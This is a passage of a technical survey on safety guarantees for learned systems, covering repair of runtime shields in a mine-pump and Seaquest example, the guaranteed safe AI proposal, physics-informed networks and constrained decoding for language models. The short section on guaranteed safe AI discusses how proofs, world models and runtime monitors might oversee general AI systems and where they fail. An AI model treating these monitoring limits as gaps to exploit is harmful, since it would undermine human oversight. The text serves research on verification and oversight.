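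### Choosing which rule gives way

Instead of weakening guarantee 1, weakening the ban on running the pump when methane is present would also have produced an achievable specification. Georgescu and colleagues (2025) explain the choice to weaken guarantee 1 by assuming that running the pump in methane is highly dangerous, which is expert knowledge from outside the specification.

Georgescu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this by first writing the mine's rules with the letters a, b and c. In that form, they find no logical reason to prefer one repair to the other. The right choice is obvious once the letters stand for water, methane and the pump. They conclude that an algorithm should keep both repairs and leave the decision to someone who knows the mine.

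The improved repair algorithm in the same paper does not follow this advice. It searches more widely and merges the best candidates, and for the mine pump it returned a single specification. The paper presents this as an advantage because nobody has to choose. But the printed specification keeps the duty to pump at high water in full and adds an exception to the ban on pumping in methane. The exception applies when methane and high water are both present at the next step, which is the case that the earlier repair treated as too dangerous.

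Under a new assumption, water and methane are present together only while the pump is off. The exception should then never apply, and the paper's results list the guarantees as unchanged. But the controller operates the pump, so it can make the assumption false by switching the pump on when both are present. An expert reading the new specification might notice this, but a program that checks only whether the specification is achievable will not.

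The 2025 repair has been proved sound, but only in the sense that the repaired specification fits the observed events, is achievable, and allows everything that the old assumptions and guarantees allowed. Georgescu and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting every assumption and guarantee would also meet these conditions. The algorithms therefore need a way to prefer small changes, and they do not always find the smallest.

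In one of the 2026 examples, a program gives two devices turns on a shared data channel. The program must not grant access while the channel is locked, and its specification assumes that the channel is never locked. When a lock occurred, the method of Buckworth and colleagues deleted both that assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. Assuming instead that every lock eventually ends would have been enough, and would have kept all the rules.

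How far to weaken an assumption is also a matter of judgement. Engineers usually prefer the weakest assumptions that still make the guarantees achievable, because the controller then works in more situations. Georgescu and colleagues (2026) argue instead for the smallest change that fits what happened. A larger change may rest on a wrong guess about what else could happen, and the next unexpected event may then break a guarantee that a different change would have preserved. However, an assumption that has barely changed is more likely to fail again.

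The wider search takes a lot of computation. For the mine pump, with its three yes-or-no variables, the algorithm explored more than 4,500 candidate specifications. Georgescu and colleagues consider it too slow to use while a system is running, and suggest preparing repairs in advance for foreseeable failures. This would give an expert time to review each repair, but it would not help with unforeseen failures.

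In the 2025 experiment, Georgescu and colleagues also had to add an assumption. They wanted to require that high water always clears eventually, but no controller can guarantee this if methane may last forever, so they assumed that periods of at least two steps without methane keep recurring. The check for achievable guarantees exposed this condition, which a hand-written controller would have left unstated.

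The monitoring program cannot detect when this assumption is violated, because the methane could still clear later. It can only warn people that the wait has become long. The pump stays off during the wait, and the water may keep rising even though no rule has been broken.

### Oxygen and divers in Seaquest

Georgescu and colleagues (2025) also tested their shield on *Seaquest*, where the policy learns from screen pixels. The player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and the specification also requires it to keep rescuing divers at four depths. The shield's model assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water, but in the test the submarine began using two once its supply fell to 48 of 64 units.

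The repair adopted the faster rate and deleted the goals of rescuing divers at the two greatest depths. If the faster rate continues, as the specification assumes, a full supply lasts 32 steps. The submarine changes its depth by 4 units per step, so a round trip to the divers at depth 68 takes 34 steps, which is longer than the supply lasts. A round trip to the divers at depth 44 takes 22 steps, so they are still within reach.

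Only the oxygen rule counted towards success. The results after five runs of 10 million training steps each were as follows:

| Learner | Success in training | Success in use | Reward in training | Reward in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 19% | 0% | 142 | 0 |
| Static shield | 100% | 0% | 224 | 0 |
| Shield repaired in advance | 100% | 100% | 262 | 76 |
| Self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | 225 | 59 |
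| Soft constraint (CPO) | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Soft constraint (PPO-Lagrangian) | 100% | 100% | 20 | 22 |

This time the soft constraints held, because both learners had become very cautious, and caution about oxygen still helps when it runs out faster. But in the mine, guarding against flooding and guarding against methane required opposite actions.

This caution led to a much lower reward, with a more than tenfold difference in training. In use, the self-repairing shield earned nearly three times as much as the soft constraints, but the results varied so much between runs that the size of this advantage is uncertain.

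Putting oxygen before the divers is easy to defend, since a submarine without oxygen cannot rescue anyone. The shield also keeps a readable record of the failed assumption and the deleted goals so that a person can review the decision, though the submarine may already be following the new rules by then.

### Other ways to prepare for a wrong model

Designers can instead widen the model until it includes everything they consider possible. The guarantee then holds in more situations, but the shield blocks more actions, as the stricter tank shield does. If the tank's model has to allow for draws of 3 litres per step, no shield exists, because the level can fall even with the valve open. The robot shields of Corsi and colleagues use a widened model that includes disturbances to the robot's movement. Their guarantee holds for every disturbance within a range that the designer has to specify.

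A designer can also leave a number open and prove safety for every value it might take. In the tank example, let D be the most the house can draw per step, between 0 and 2 litres. Closing the valve is safe when the tank holds at least 1 + 3D litres, which is 4 litres if D is 1 and 7 litres if D is 2. The shield can start with D at 2 and lower it, without a new proof, when there is good evidence for a smaller value.

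Months of readings at or below 1 litre do not prove that D is 1, because the family may have guests next week and use more. A narrow pipe that cannot carry more than 1 litre per step would be better evidence. Georgescu and colleagues (2025) point out that methods that adapt such parameters keep the structure of the proof fixed. No value of D describes a valve that sticks, so a sticking valve would still void the guarantee. Shields that update only the probabilities in a fixed model have a similar limitation, because an event missing from the model has no probability to update.

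A third option is to learn the model from data, which requires less expert knowledge at the start. According to Georgescu and colleagues, these methods typically recover strong guarantees only once the learned model is accurate enough. Data from the training mine would not have helped, because water and methane never coincided there. A learned model could easily have contained the same false assumption as the hand-written one, and the assumption would have been harder to find among the model's parameters than in a list of four rules. Insulin-dosing shields that rely on learned glucose models have the same problem when a new patient responds differently.

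An engineer can combine these methods, for example by using a wide range for the draw, learning a narrower one from data, and keeping a monitor and a fallback for events outside both. Each addition handles some errors in the model, but people still have to decide which possibilities to include and which rule to break when the system cannot follow them all.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to extend this scheme to AI systems in general, including those with broad abilities. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The aim is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

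The main objection is that the world model may be wrong. The mine's model had three variables and two assumptions, and one of the assumptions was false. An AI system that gives medical advice or writes software affects people, companies and other programs, and nobody has a reliable mathematical description of how they will respond. A proof about such a system could be flawless but rest on a model that differs from the real world in a way that matters.

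One reply is that the model can give ranges or several possible explanations instead of an exact prediction, and the proof can cover all of them. This works in the tank as long as the range stops at 2 litres. It is much less clear whether it works for human behaviour, because a range wide enough to include everything people might do could leave the system with no permitted action.

A stronger reply is that anyone who writes a proof has to state their assumptions. Others can then dispute them, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs. The self-repairing shield could respond to methane at high water only because someone had written down the assumption that the two never coincide. An unshielded policy also depends on the conditions it was trained in, but there is no list of those conditions to check.

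Monitoring helps only if there is still time to act and something safe to do. A drone can land and a car can often brake, but it is harder to name a safe fallback for an AI system that runs a hospital's supplies, since stopping may cause harm. The specification is also hard to write, because broad terms such as "harm" have to be defined exactly enough for a proof. Even in the mine example, where everyone could agree that an explosion was worse than rising water, the improved repair algorithm weakened the wrong rule.

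The case for guaranteed safe AI is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, reliable sensors and a safe way to stop. For general systems, a proof could still rule out particular failures, such as a program sending data to an address outside a permitted list. But proving a limit on the probability of any serious harm would require a model of nearly everything the system could affect.

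## Building physical laws into a learned model

The shields described so far mostly relied on environment models that engineers wrote by hand. Engineers can also build a physics-informed model, which is learned from data and constrained by trusted physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. Such a model usually predicts how a system will behave, such as how hot a tank will be in ten hours, and a person or another program chooses the action. The law can be a soft constraint, added as a penalty in training, or a hard one, enforced on every output.

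### Adding an equation to the loss

Suppose a tank of water at 60 °C cools in a room at 20 °C. By Newton's law of cooling, its temperature T falls at a rate proportional to the difference between the tank and the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − 20)

Here k describes how quickly the tank loses heat, say 0.1 per hour. A neural network takes the time t and returns a predicted temperature f(t). The residual is the amount by which this prediction fails to satisfy the equation:

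r(t) = f′(t) + k(f(t) − 20)

If the network predicts 45 °C after five hours, falling by 2 degrees per hour, but the law requires a fall of 2.5 degrees per hour, the residual is 0.5 degrees per hour. The program computes the slope f′(t) exactly by differentiating the network's formula, so it can check the prediction against the law at any moment, even one without a thermometer reading. The moments it checks are called collocation points.

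Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(tᵢ) − Tᵢ)² + w₁ (1/M) Σⱼ r(sⱼ)² + w₂ (f(0) − 60)²

The first part is the error on N thermometer readings. The second is the average squared residual at M collocation points. The third, the initial term, keeps the prediction close to the known starting temperature. If the quantity also varies in space, similar boundary terms keep it close to known values at the edges. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts.

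An ordinary network trained on three readings from the first two hours could predict almost anything for the tenth. With the law in the loss, only one curve that starts at 60 °C has zero residual everywhere, and it gives 34.7 °C after ten hours. The law thus replaces some of the measurements and keeps predictions plausible beyond the range of the readings. Some networks need no readings. In *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, Andersen and Matsubara (2026) train theirs only on the equation, the starting state and the conditions at the edges, following a design that Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis published in 2019.

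A low loss does not guarantee that the law holds at any particular moment. With 100 collocation points, an average squared residual of 0.01 could mean a residual of 0.1 at every point, or a residual of 1 at one point and zero at the others. The program does not check the law between these points. Training may also leave a larger residual if that fits noisy readings more closely.

*The limits of exactness* (Jagtap, 2026) points out that even with exact derivatives, a network can have the right slope at every collocation point and still predict a negative density between two of them, or slowly lose energy over a long simulation. Small errors also compound when a model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich, 2025) gives this as a reason not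 to rely on penalties in safety-critical systems.

### Projection and completion

Engineers often connect several learned models in a chain, each representing part of a plant. If each of ten models fails to account for 0.5 per cent of the material passing through it, nearly 5 per cent is missing by the end. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, give this accumulation as a reason to enforce the balance equations as hard constraints.

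Two methods are commonly used to make a network's outputs obey a physical law. Projection, which *Pinet* uses, moves the outputs to the nearest permitted values. In completion, the network predicts some of the variables and the program solves the law's equations for the rest.

Suppose an electric heater supplies 10 kW. Some of the heat, q₁, warms the water, and the rest, q₂, escapes, so q₁ + q₂ = 10. The network predicts 7.4 and 3.2, which add up to 10.6. Projection removes the excess of 0.6 by subtracting 0.3 from each, giving 7.1 and 2.9. For any set of independent linear laws By = b, the corrected output is

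y* = y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(By − b)

The last bracketed term is the violation, which is 0.6 here. B is the row (1, 1), so BBᵀ is 2 and the correction lowers each variable by half the violation, or 0.3.

If the true values are 7.5 and 2.5, projection reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.50 to 0.32. Projection always reduces this sum when the linear law is true and the prediction violates it. The true values lie on the line of permitted values, and moving the prediction to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to every other point on the line. But even when the law is correct, projection can make an individual prediction worse, as it does here for q₁, where the error grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

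Completion could keep the prediction of 7.4 for q₁ and calculate q₂ as 2.6, which leaves both off by 0.1. If it kept the prediction of 3.2 for q₂ instead, it would calculate q₁ as 6.8, and both would be off by 0.7. Completion works best when the designer knows which variable the network predicts well.

Projection can use such knowledge too. In *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026), the network estimates a variance for each output, and the correction moves the less certain outputs further. If the variances of q₁ and q₂ are 0.01 and 0.09, the correction takes a tenth of the excess from q₁ and the rest from q₂, leaving 7.34 and 2.66. A tolerance setting can also relax the law. A tolerance of 0.1 would halve the correction.

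Marsh and colleagues tested this on a simulated lithium-ion battery, using two laws: the voltage had to equal the sum of its components, and the total heat had to equal the reversible heat plus the irreversible heat. The typical violation was more than 100 times smaller for voltage and more than 10,000 times smaller for heat than in a similar network without the laws, at about the same accuracy.

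Training also set a tolerance for each law, which Marsh and colleagues interpret as learning from the data how strictly the law should apply. This worked for voltage, where the tolerance became very small. For heat, the logarithm of the tolerance began with an average of −2 and a spread of 1 and ended at −1.99 and 1.00, so the data seem to have added almost nothing to the initial guess.

### Curved laws and differential equations

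Many laws are nonlinear. The heat carried by a pipe depends on flow multiplied by temperature, so if a network predicts both, the permitted values form a curve and the formula above no longer applies. Like Goertzen and colleagues, Iftakher and colleagues make repeated small corrections, each treating the curve as locally straight. If the corrections converge, the output satisfies the law, but it may not be the nearest permitted point.

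Differential equations are even harder to enforce because they restrict the slope of the prediction as well as its value. *DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) treats the derivatives as separate outputs and projects them onto the equation. Training then moves the slopes of the network's own curve towards these corrected derivatives. The corrected derivatives satisfy the equation, but the curve's slopes match them only as closely as training achieves. Golder and colleagues found that predictions before and after projection became so similar that users might skip the projection to save time, which would turn the hard constraint back into a soft one.

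An engineer who wants to know what a small change in an input will do depends on a model's slopes, which can be wrong even when its predictions are accurate. In a smaller experiment, Golder and colleagues trained networks to find the two roots of a quadratic equation from the roots' sum and product. A plain network and one with a penalty both predicted the roots almost perfectly. But for the first root, the plain network's slopes and one of the penalised network's two slopes fitted worse than a constant guess would have. A network that projected its answers onto the known sum and product got both the roots and the slopes right.

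A third design builds the known physics into the model and learns only what is missing. In the tank example, the program would calculate the heat loss from Newton's law, and a network would add a term for draughts. Spotorno and colleagues use this structure for a battery whose wear they cannot fully describe. The network doesn't have to relearn established physics, but the learned term can be large enough to cancel the known one. The researchers therefore add a projection after each time step where a quantity must stay fixed, such as the length of a pendulum. They report that consistency has to be balanced against the amount of computation and numerical stability.

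### Training with the correction in place

Adding a projection to a trained network guarantees that its output meets the constraint, but the answer can be poor. Suppose two boilers must together supply 10 kW, and running them at y₁ and y₂ kW costs y₁² + 4y₂². A network trained only to minimise cost would switch both off. The projection would then move this answer to the nearest permitted point, 5 kW each, at a cost of 125, although the cheapest permitted plan is 8 kW and 2 kW, at a cost of 80. *Pinet* illustrates the same problem with an example in which the unconstrained answer grows without bound.

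The usual remedy is to train with the correction in place, so that the network learns which raw outputs lead to good corrected ones. Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter did this in 2021 with DC3, which uses completion to satisfy the equations and then adjusts the result to satisfy the inequalities. This training is slow because the program must run several correction steps for every example and trace each weight's effect through all of them.

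Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, object that this also lets the network rely on the correction. If the correction removes every violation during training, the network doesn't learn to avoid violations itself. Policies trained behind a shield depended on it in a similar way. Aebersold and colleagues instead run one correction step per training example and measure the remaining violation. If a constraint is still unsatisfied after that step, training penalises the network's raw violations of it more heavily. If one step is enough, the penalty shrinks. After training, the model may take up to ten correction steps.

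On six artificial problems with known best answers, this method satisfied the constraints in every test case. A network trained with ordinary penalties and given the same correction only afterwards also satisfied almost all of them, but its solutions were generally much worse. DC3 often failed because its completion step became unstable. On DC3's benchmark, which plans electricity generation under power-flow constraints, this method trained 2.5 times faster. Its computational advantage depends on the number of constraints, since each one requires a separate derivative calculation. With 90 constraints, another method that avoids these separate calculations needed fewer derivative calculations in total per training step.

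Adding the correction afterwards can still work for some tasks. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained model that turns random noise into a solution of a physical equation over many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished solution, projects it onto conservation laws and boundary conditions, and carries the correction back to the current step. The model needs no retraining, and errors were up to 99.5 per cent lower than with rival methods. Later steps can adapt to each correction, which a single projection at the end would not allow.

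### Accuracy against violations

Iftakher and colleagues compared three networks of the same size: one with no physics, one with a penalty and one with projection. One task was to predict the output of a distillation column that separates two refrigerants. Another was to blend fuels with different sulphur contents. The results on new cases were as follows:

| Task | Measure | No physics | Penalty | Projection |
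|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, four linear laws | Squared error | 0.00019 | 0.00065 | 0.00015 |
| | Average violation | 0.0069 | 0.011 | 0.00000009 |
| Distillation, all six laws | Squared error | 0.00000004 | 0.087 | 0.11 |
| | Average violation | 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.00000002 |
| Fuel blending | Squared error | 68 | 71 | 92 |
| | Average violation | 551 | 29 | 0.00001 |

With the four linear laws, projection was best on both measures. It also took little compute, since the correction is a single formula. The curved laws required up to 30 correction steps for the column and 100 for the blending task.

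In the test with all six laws, the plain network matched the data almost perfectly but violated the laws badly, which is hard to explain unless the data themselves violate the laws as written. Iftakher and colleagues say that the data satisfy the four linear laws to about one part in a billion. That leaves the two laws that balance the amount of each refrigerant entering and leaving the column. Either the data or the written form of those laws must be wrong, or the data and the laws use different conventions. Projection removed the violations but made the squared error nearly three million times larger, so it would look successful if judged by the violation score alone.

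### Training failures when the equation is right

Physics-informed networks sometimes fail on simple equations with known solutions. The standard example is the convection equation:

∂u/∂t + 50 ∂u/∂x = 0

The advection equation describes a shape that moves at a constant speed without changing. At speed 50, a sine wave on a loop of length 2π travels round about eight times in one unit of time. Networks trained on this equation work at low speeds, but at speed 50 they often predict a value near zero almost everywhere.

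An output of zero everywhere satisfies the equation and conflicts only with the starting wave. The network's output can therefore match the wave at the start and drop to zero soon afterwards. The residual is large during the drop, but it adds little to the loss if the drop falls between collocation points.

Researchers first looked for the cause of these training failures in the optimisation. In 2021, Aditi Krishnapriyan and colleagues argued that training got stuck at a poor solution behind a barrier of higher loss. Others blamed badly balanced loss terms, or information that failed to spread from the starting state. In 2025, Chenhui Xu and colleagues attributed the failures to rounding, because many runs that failed with 32-bit numbers succeeded with 64-bit numbers.

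Andersen and Matsubara argue that the main cause of failure is overfitting. In failed networks, the residual dipped at the collocation points and rose between them. The loss on the training points fell while the loss on fresh points stayed high. They also tested a wave equation that 64-bit networks had solved with about 10,000 collocation points. With only 144 points inside the domain, the 64-bit network failed too, as expected with overfitting, because fewer points are easier to memorise.

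Their remedy adds a penalty on the slope of the residual, which stops a network from reducing the residual at one point while letting it rise sharply nearby. Combined with 64-bit numbers, this cut the average error on the convection equation to 0.0005 per cent with 800 points, including those at the start and edges. The best earlier method they compared had an error of 0.6 per cent with 10,403 points. The extra derivatives roughly double the computation for each point, but training needs far fewer points and converges sooner.

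The older explanation still holds for some equations. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which produces sharp boundaries between regions, the losses on training points and fresh points stalled together, and switching to 64-bit numbers fixed the problem. Andersen and Matsubara class this as a real optimisation difficulty. Their failed convection runs used only 400 interior points, so those runs do not directly show why 32-bit networks failed on the much denser grids of earlier work.

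Checking the residual at fresh points is an easy precaution, since the program can calculate it anywhere without new measurements. But this only tests whether the network satisfies the equation it was given.

### When the equation is wrong

If the tank's true heat-loss coefficient is 0.15 instead of 0.1, the water will be at 28.9 °C after ten hours. A network trained with 0.1 will predict 34.7 °C, and its residual will be zero at every point, including points not used in training. A hard constraint can also enforce a wrong value. If the heater's meter reads 10 kW when the heater supplies 11 kW, projection will make every prediction add up to 10 kW.

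An example that Iftakher and colleagues present as a test of inequalities shows the effect clearly. The networks had to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2, under the rule that y must not exceed x. The rule is false for every x above 1. Projection reduced the violation to a billionth but raised the squared error from 0.03 to 0.99. The best prediction the rule permits is y = x, which has an average squared error of about 1.03, so the network did about as well as the rule allowed.

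McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, studied wrong coefficients in real fluid equations. One test was a square cavity full of fluid with a sliding lid. The Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity, should have been 400. They trained networks with values that were too high and compared the resulting flow with that of correctly specified networks:

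| Error in the Reynolds number | Training loss | Difference in the predicted flow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0088 | – |
| 5% | 0.0089 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.0082 | 26% |
| 20% | 0.0084 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.0089 | 56% |
| 100% | 0.0071 | 71% |

The loss did not reveal the mistake, because it measures agreement with the equation used in training. It can even be lower for the wrong value. Raising the Reynolds number from 400 to 600 shrinks the viscosity term, and so its contribution to the residual, by a third. After 25,000 training steps, a separate set of networks trained at 600 had an average loss of 0.0063, compared with 0.0075 for those trained at 400.

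The differences in flow are not all due to the wrong number. Each row averages three networks whose results varied widely, and a 5 per cent error appears to do more harm than a 10 per cent one. Even correctly specified networks differed from published reference values by 10 to 63 per cent. The effect also depends on the equation. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, tripling the coefficient changed the true solution by only 7 per cent and the networks' solutions by 8 per cent.

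At a Reynolds number of 100, wrong coefficients raised the loss by up to about four times. But an engineer with a single network would not know what loss to expect, and 38 per cent of the networks with correct coefficients also exceeded the alarm threshold that McShannon and Dietrich tried. None of these networks used measurements of the flow. A loss term for fitting such measurements would have conflicted with a wrong coefficient and could have exposed it.

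### Auditing the coefficient

McShannon and Dietrich propose a check that needs only the trained network. They write the residual as A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, B contains the terms it multiplies and A contains everything else. Both are lists of values at many points. The coefficient that best fits the network's predictions is

ν̂ = (A · B) / (B · B)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the tank, A is the slope of the predicted temperature, B is −(T − 20), and k takes the place of ν. Suppose the network predicts a slope of −6.1 degrees per hour at 60 °C and −2.9 at 40 °C. Then A · B = 244 + 58 = 302 and B · B = 1,600 + 400 = 2,000, so the estimate is 0.151. If the documentation gives 0.1, somebody has made a mistake.

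In the cavity, the formula returned Reynolds numbers of 99 to 103 for networks trained at 100, and 149 to 152 for networks trained at 150. On Burgers' equation, the audit flagged every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2 per cent or more, 9 of 12 that were wrong by 1 per cent, and 3 of 300 correct ones. The estimate is less reliable when a network satisfies its own equation poorly. Its error was 11.9 per cent with an ordinary lid, which makes the velocity jump at the corners of the cavity in a way no smooth network can represent, and 0.085 per cent with a smoothed lid.

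The audit can detect translation errors, such as a unit mix-up or an outdated configuration file, but it cannot detect a false rule. If the expert's documented coefficient is wrong, the network still matches the documentation, so the audit does not flag the error.

McShannon and Dietrich found a related blind spot in an equation whose solutions become infinitely steep at a certain rate. Designers use this rate in both the equation and the network's architecture, to give the predictions the right overall shape. When only the equation had the wrong rate, the estimate shifted by about half the error, but the conflict raised the residual enough to reveal a mistake of 0.2 per cent. When both had the same wrong rate, the residual looked normal for errors of up to 2 per cent, and the formula returned the wrong rate. Researchers looking for an unknown rate have no correct value to compare it with,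 so they would have to retrain the network at many different rates, to much higher precision, and see which gives the smallest residual.

### Learning a correction to an approximate law

If engineers know that a law is only approximate, they can let the model learn the difference. Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, use two networks. The first predicts the solution u from an input v, such as a starting state. The second predicts a correction c, and training pushes their combination towards

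N₀(u, v) + c(u, v) = 0

where N₀ is the residual of the approximate law. Without measurements this equation would be useless, because c could cancel any residual and every prediction would satisfy it. A data term therefore ties u to observed values.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, each with a deliberate mistake in the law. In the first, the reaction term left out the concentration. In the second, Burgers' equation lacked the term by which the fluid carries itself along. The third treated a fluid whose viscosity changes with the flow as an ordinary one, and the fourth treated a rubber-like beam as if its response were linear. The errors on new cases were as follows:

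| Problem | Wrong law | Data only | Wrong law with correction | Right law | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 161% | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.09% | 1,000 cases, 100 readings each |
| Burgers | 8.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2,000 cases |
| Cavity, horizontal velocity | 22% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1,000 cases, 250 velocity and 6,561 pressure readings each |
| Beam | 1.15% | 0.42% | 0.21% | 0.05% | 200 cases, 200 interior readings each |

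In every problem, the model trained with a wrong law predicted less accurately than the network trained on data alone. With the correction, the error was roughly half that of the data-only network, so an approximate law was still useful once the model could depart from it. But the method needs many readings from inside the system, and part of the appeal of physics-informed training was that it could work without them. In a harder version of the reaction problem, with only five readings, the average prediction stayed close to the truth but the uncertainty grew. All the readings came from simulations, and the test cases resembled the training cases.

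A model can predict well under familiar conditions even when its learned correction is inaccurate, so the correction should not be treated as a newly discovered law. In the Burgers tests, which included two other mistakes in the equation, Ma and colleagues predicted the solution to within about 1 per cent, but the learned missing term was off by 19 to 25 per cent. Such errors may matter more when conditions change.

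### A consistent prediction and a safe action

Physical laws exclude impossible outcomes, but they allow most harmful ones. A battery model can predict reversible and irreversible heat that add up exactly to the total while the battery is about to catch fire. A glucose simulator can account for every gram of sugar in a patient whose blood glucose is falling dangerously, and a plan for a power grid can satisfy the power-flow equations while it overloads a line.

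Choosing a safe action therefore requires a separate limit, such as a maximum temperature, and a way to enforce it. A shield could use a physics-informed model to predict each action's outcome, but it would also need a bound on the prediction error. If the water must stay below 60 °C and predictions may be up to 3 degrees too low, the shield can permit only actions with a predicted temperature below 57 °C. Satisfying the energy balance does not establish that error bound. In the heater example, projection made the two heat flows add up to exactly 10 kW but quadrupled the error in one of them.

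## Restricting what a language model can write

Constrained decoding can guarantee that a language model writes a valid diagnosis code, but not that the patient has the disease.

### Masking and rescaling

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text so far. A program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

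Constrained decoding acts just before each pick. The program masks the forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the others so that they add up to 1 again:

q(v) = p(v) / α if token v is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and α is the total probability of the permitted tokens before masking. Suppose a form has a field for whether a patient smokes, and the field accepts only "yes" or "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and "unclear" 0.6, then α is 0.4. Masking raises "yes" to 0.75 and "no" to 0.25, and readers of the form can't tell that the model's most likely answer was "unclear".

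The permitted tokens can come from a grammar, a list or a database. With a grammar, a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may follow, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. A computer program can be grammatical and still fail when it runs, so *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) also tracks which variables exist and their types.

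If the allowed outputs form a list, the program can build a prefix tree, in which entries that begin the same way share a branch. Suppose the list contains only three codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which doctors and statisticians use to classify illnesses: I48 (atrial fibrillation), I63.9 (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) and I64 (a stroke of unspecified type). After "I6" the model may continue with "3" or "4", and after "I63" only with ".9".

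In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) compute the permitted tokens for every point in such a tree in advance. Preparing a list of 100,000 entries took 67 milliseconds. A list of that size could hold all 74,719 codes in the American version of the ICD. The commercial services they cite accepted at most about 120 entries for Google's Gemini and 1,000 for OpenAI's models.

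### Coding causes of death

Specialists at Portugal's health directorate read each death certificate and assign an ICD code to the underlying cause. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on about 675,000 certificates and restricted its answers to valid ICD-10 codes.

On certificates it had not seen, the model chose the same full code as the human coders in 80.6 per cent of cases, and a code from the same broad chapter in 92.5 per cent. A version with a conventional classification layer matched the full code in 81.1 per cent of cases. That version is also limited to codes on the list, so the comparison does not show how much the constraint contributed.

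Every answer was a valid code, but about one in five was wrong. Accuracy was much lower for less common kinds of death, at 53 per cent for people under 25 and 44 per cent for external causes such as accidents. On certificates from the last six months of 2021, later than any in the training data, accuracy fell to 74.7 per cent.

### Why masking distorts probabilities

Masking can cause wrong answers beyond those that come from the model. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The rule permits 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. Discarding the 15 forbidden strings and rescaling the rest would give each permitted string a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent.

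Masking produces 00000 half the time. At the first step, both digits can still lead to a permitted string, so the mask removes nothing and the model writes 0 with probability 1/2. If it writes 0, the mask forces the other four digits to be 0 as well. The other 16 permitted strings each have probability 1/32. This happens because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to reach one.

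Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the same effect in a programming task. The model had to name the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The old name, matrix_rank, no longer worked, and the correct answer was linalg.matrix_rank.

| Function | Valid in this version | Model's probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
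| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask allowed "matrix" because some valid names begin that way. After "matrix_", the model put 99.59 per cent of its probability on "rank", which the mask removed. Rescaling the remaining probabilities made "power" almost certain. Before masking, the model gave the correct function almost 100 times the probability of matrix_power, but masking made matrix_power the most likely answer.

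### Measuring the distortion

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the distortion at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over the tokens the program might now pick. Masking raises the probability of every permitted token by the same factor, 1/α, so the average is simply

distortion per step = log(1/α)

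With natural logarithms, the distortion is 0.11 if α is 0.9 and 2.30 if α is 0.1. The distortions add up over a text, so one step with α at 0.1 adds more distortion than 21 steps with α at 0.9.

Masking also changes how likely whole texts are relative to one another. It divides each valid text's original probability by the product of the α values at each step. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16 and the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, α is always 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking therefore raises the probability most for texts in which the model put little probability on the permitted tokens.

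The measure combines avoidable distortion with the change that the rule requires. Even the ideal result, which gives each valid string a probability of 1/17, has a divergence of log(32/17), or 0.63, from the unconstrained model. Masking has an average total of 1.39, so a better method could avoid only 0.75. Similarly, if every valid answer must start with the same bracket, α may be very small at that step, but masking there leaves the relative probabilities of the valid answers unchanged.

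### Restoring the model's probabilities

The exact correction uses the chance of a valid ending. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula

p*(v) = p(v) · h(text + v) / h(text)

where h is the probability that the model would finish a given text validly without any mask. In the binary example, h is 17/32 before the first digit, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, as it should be.

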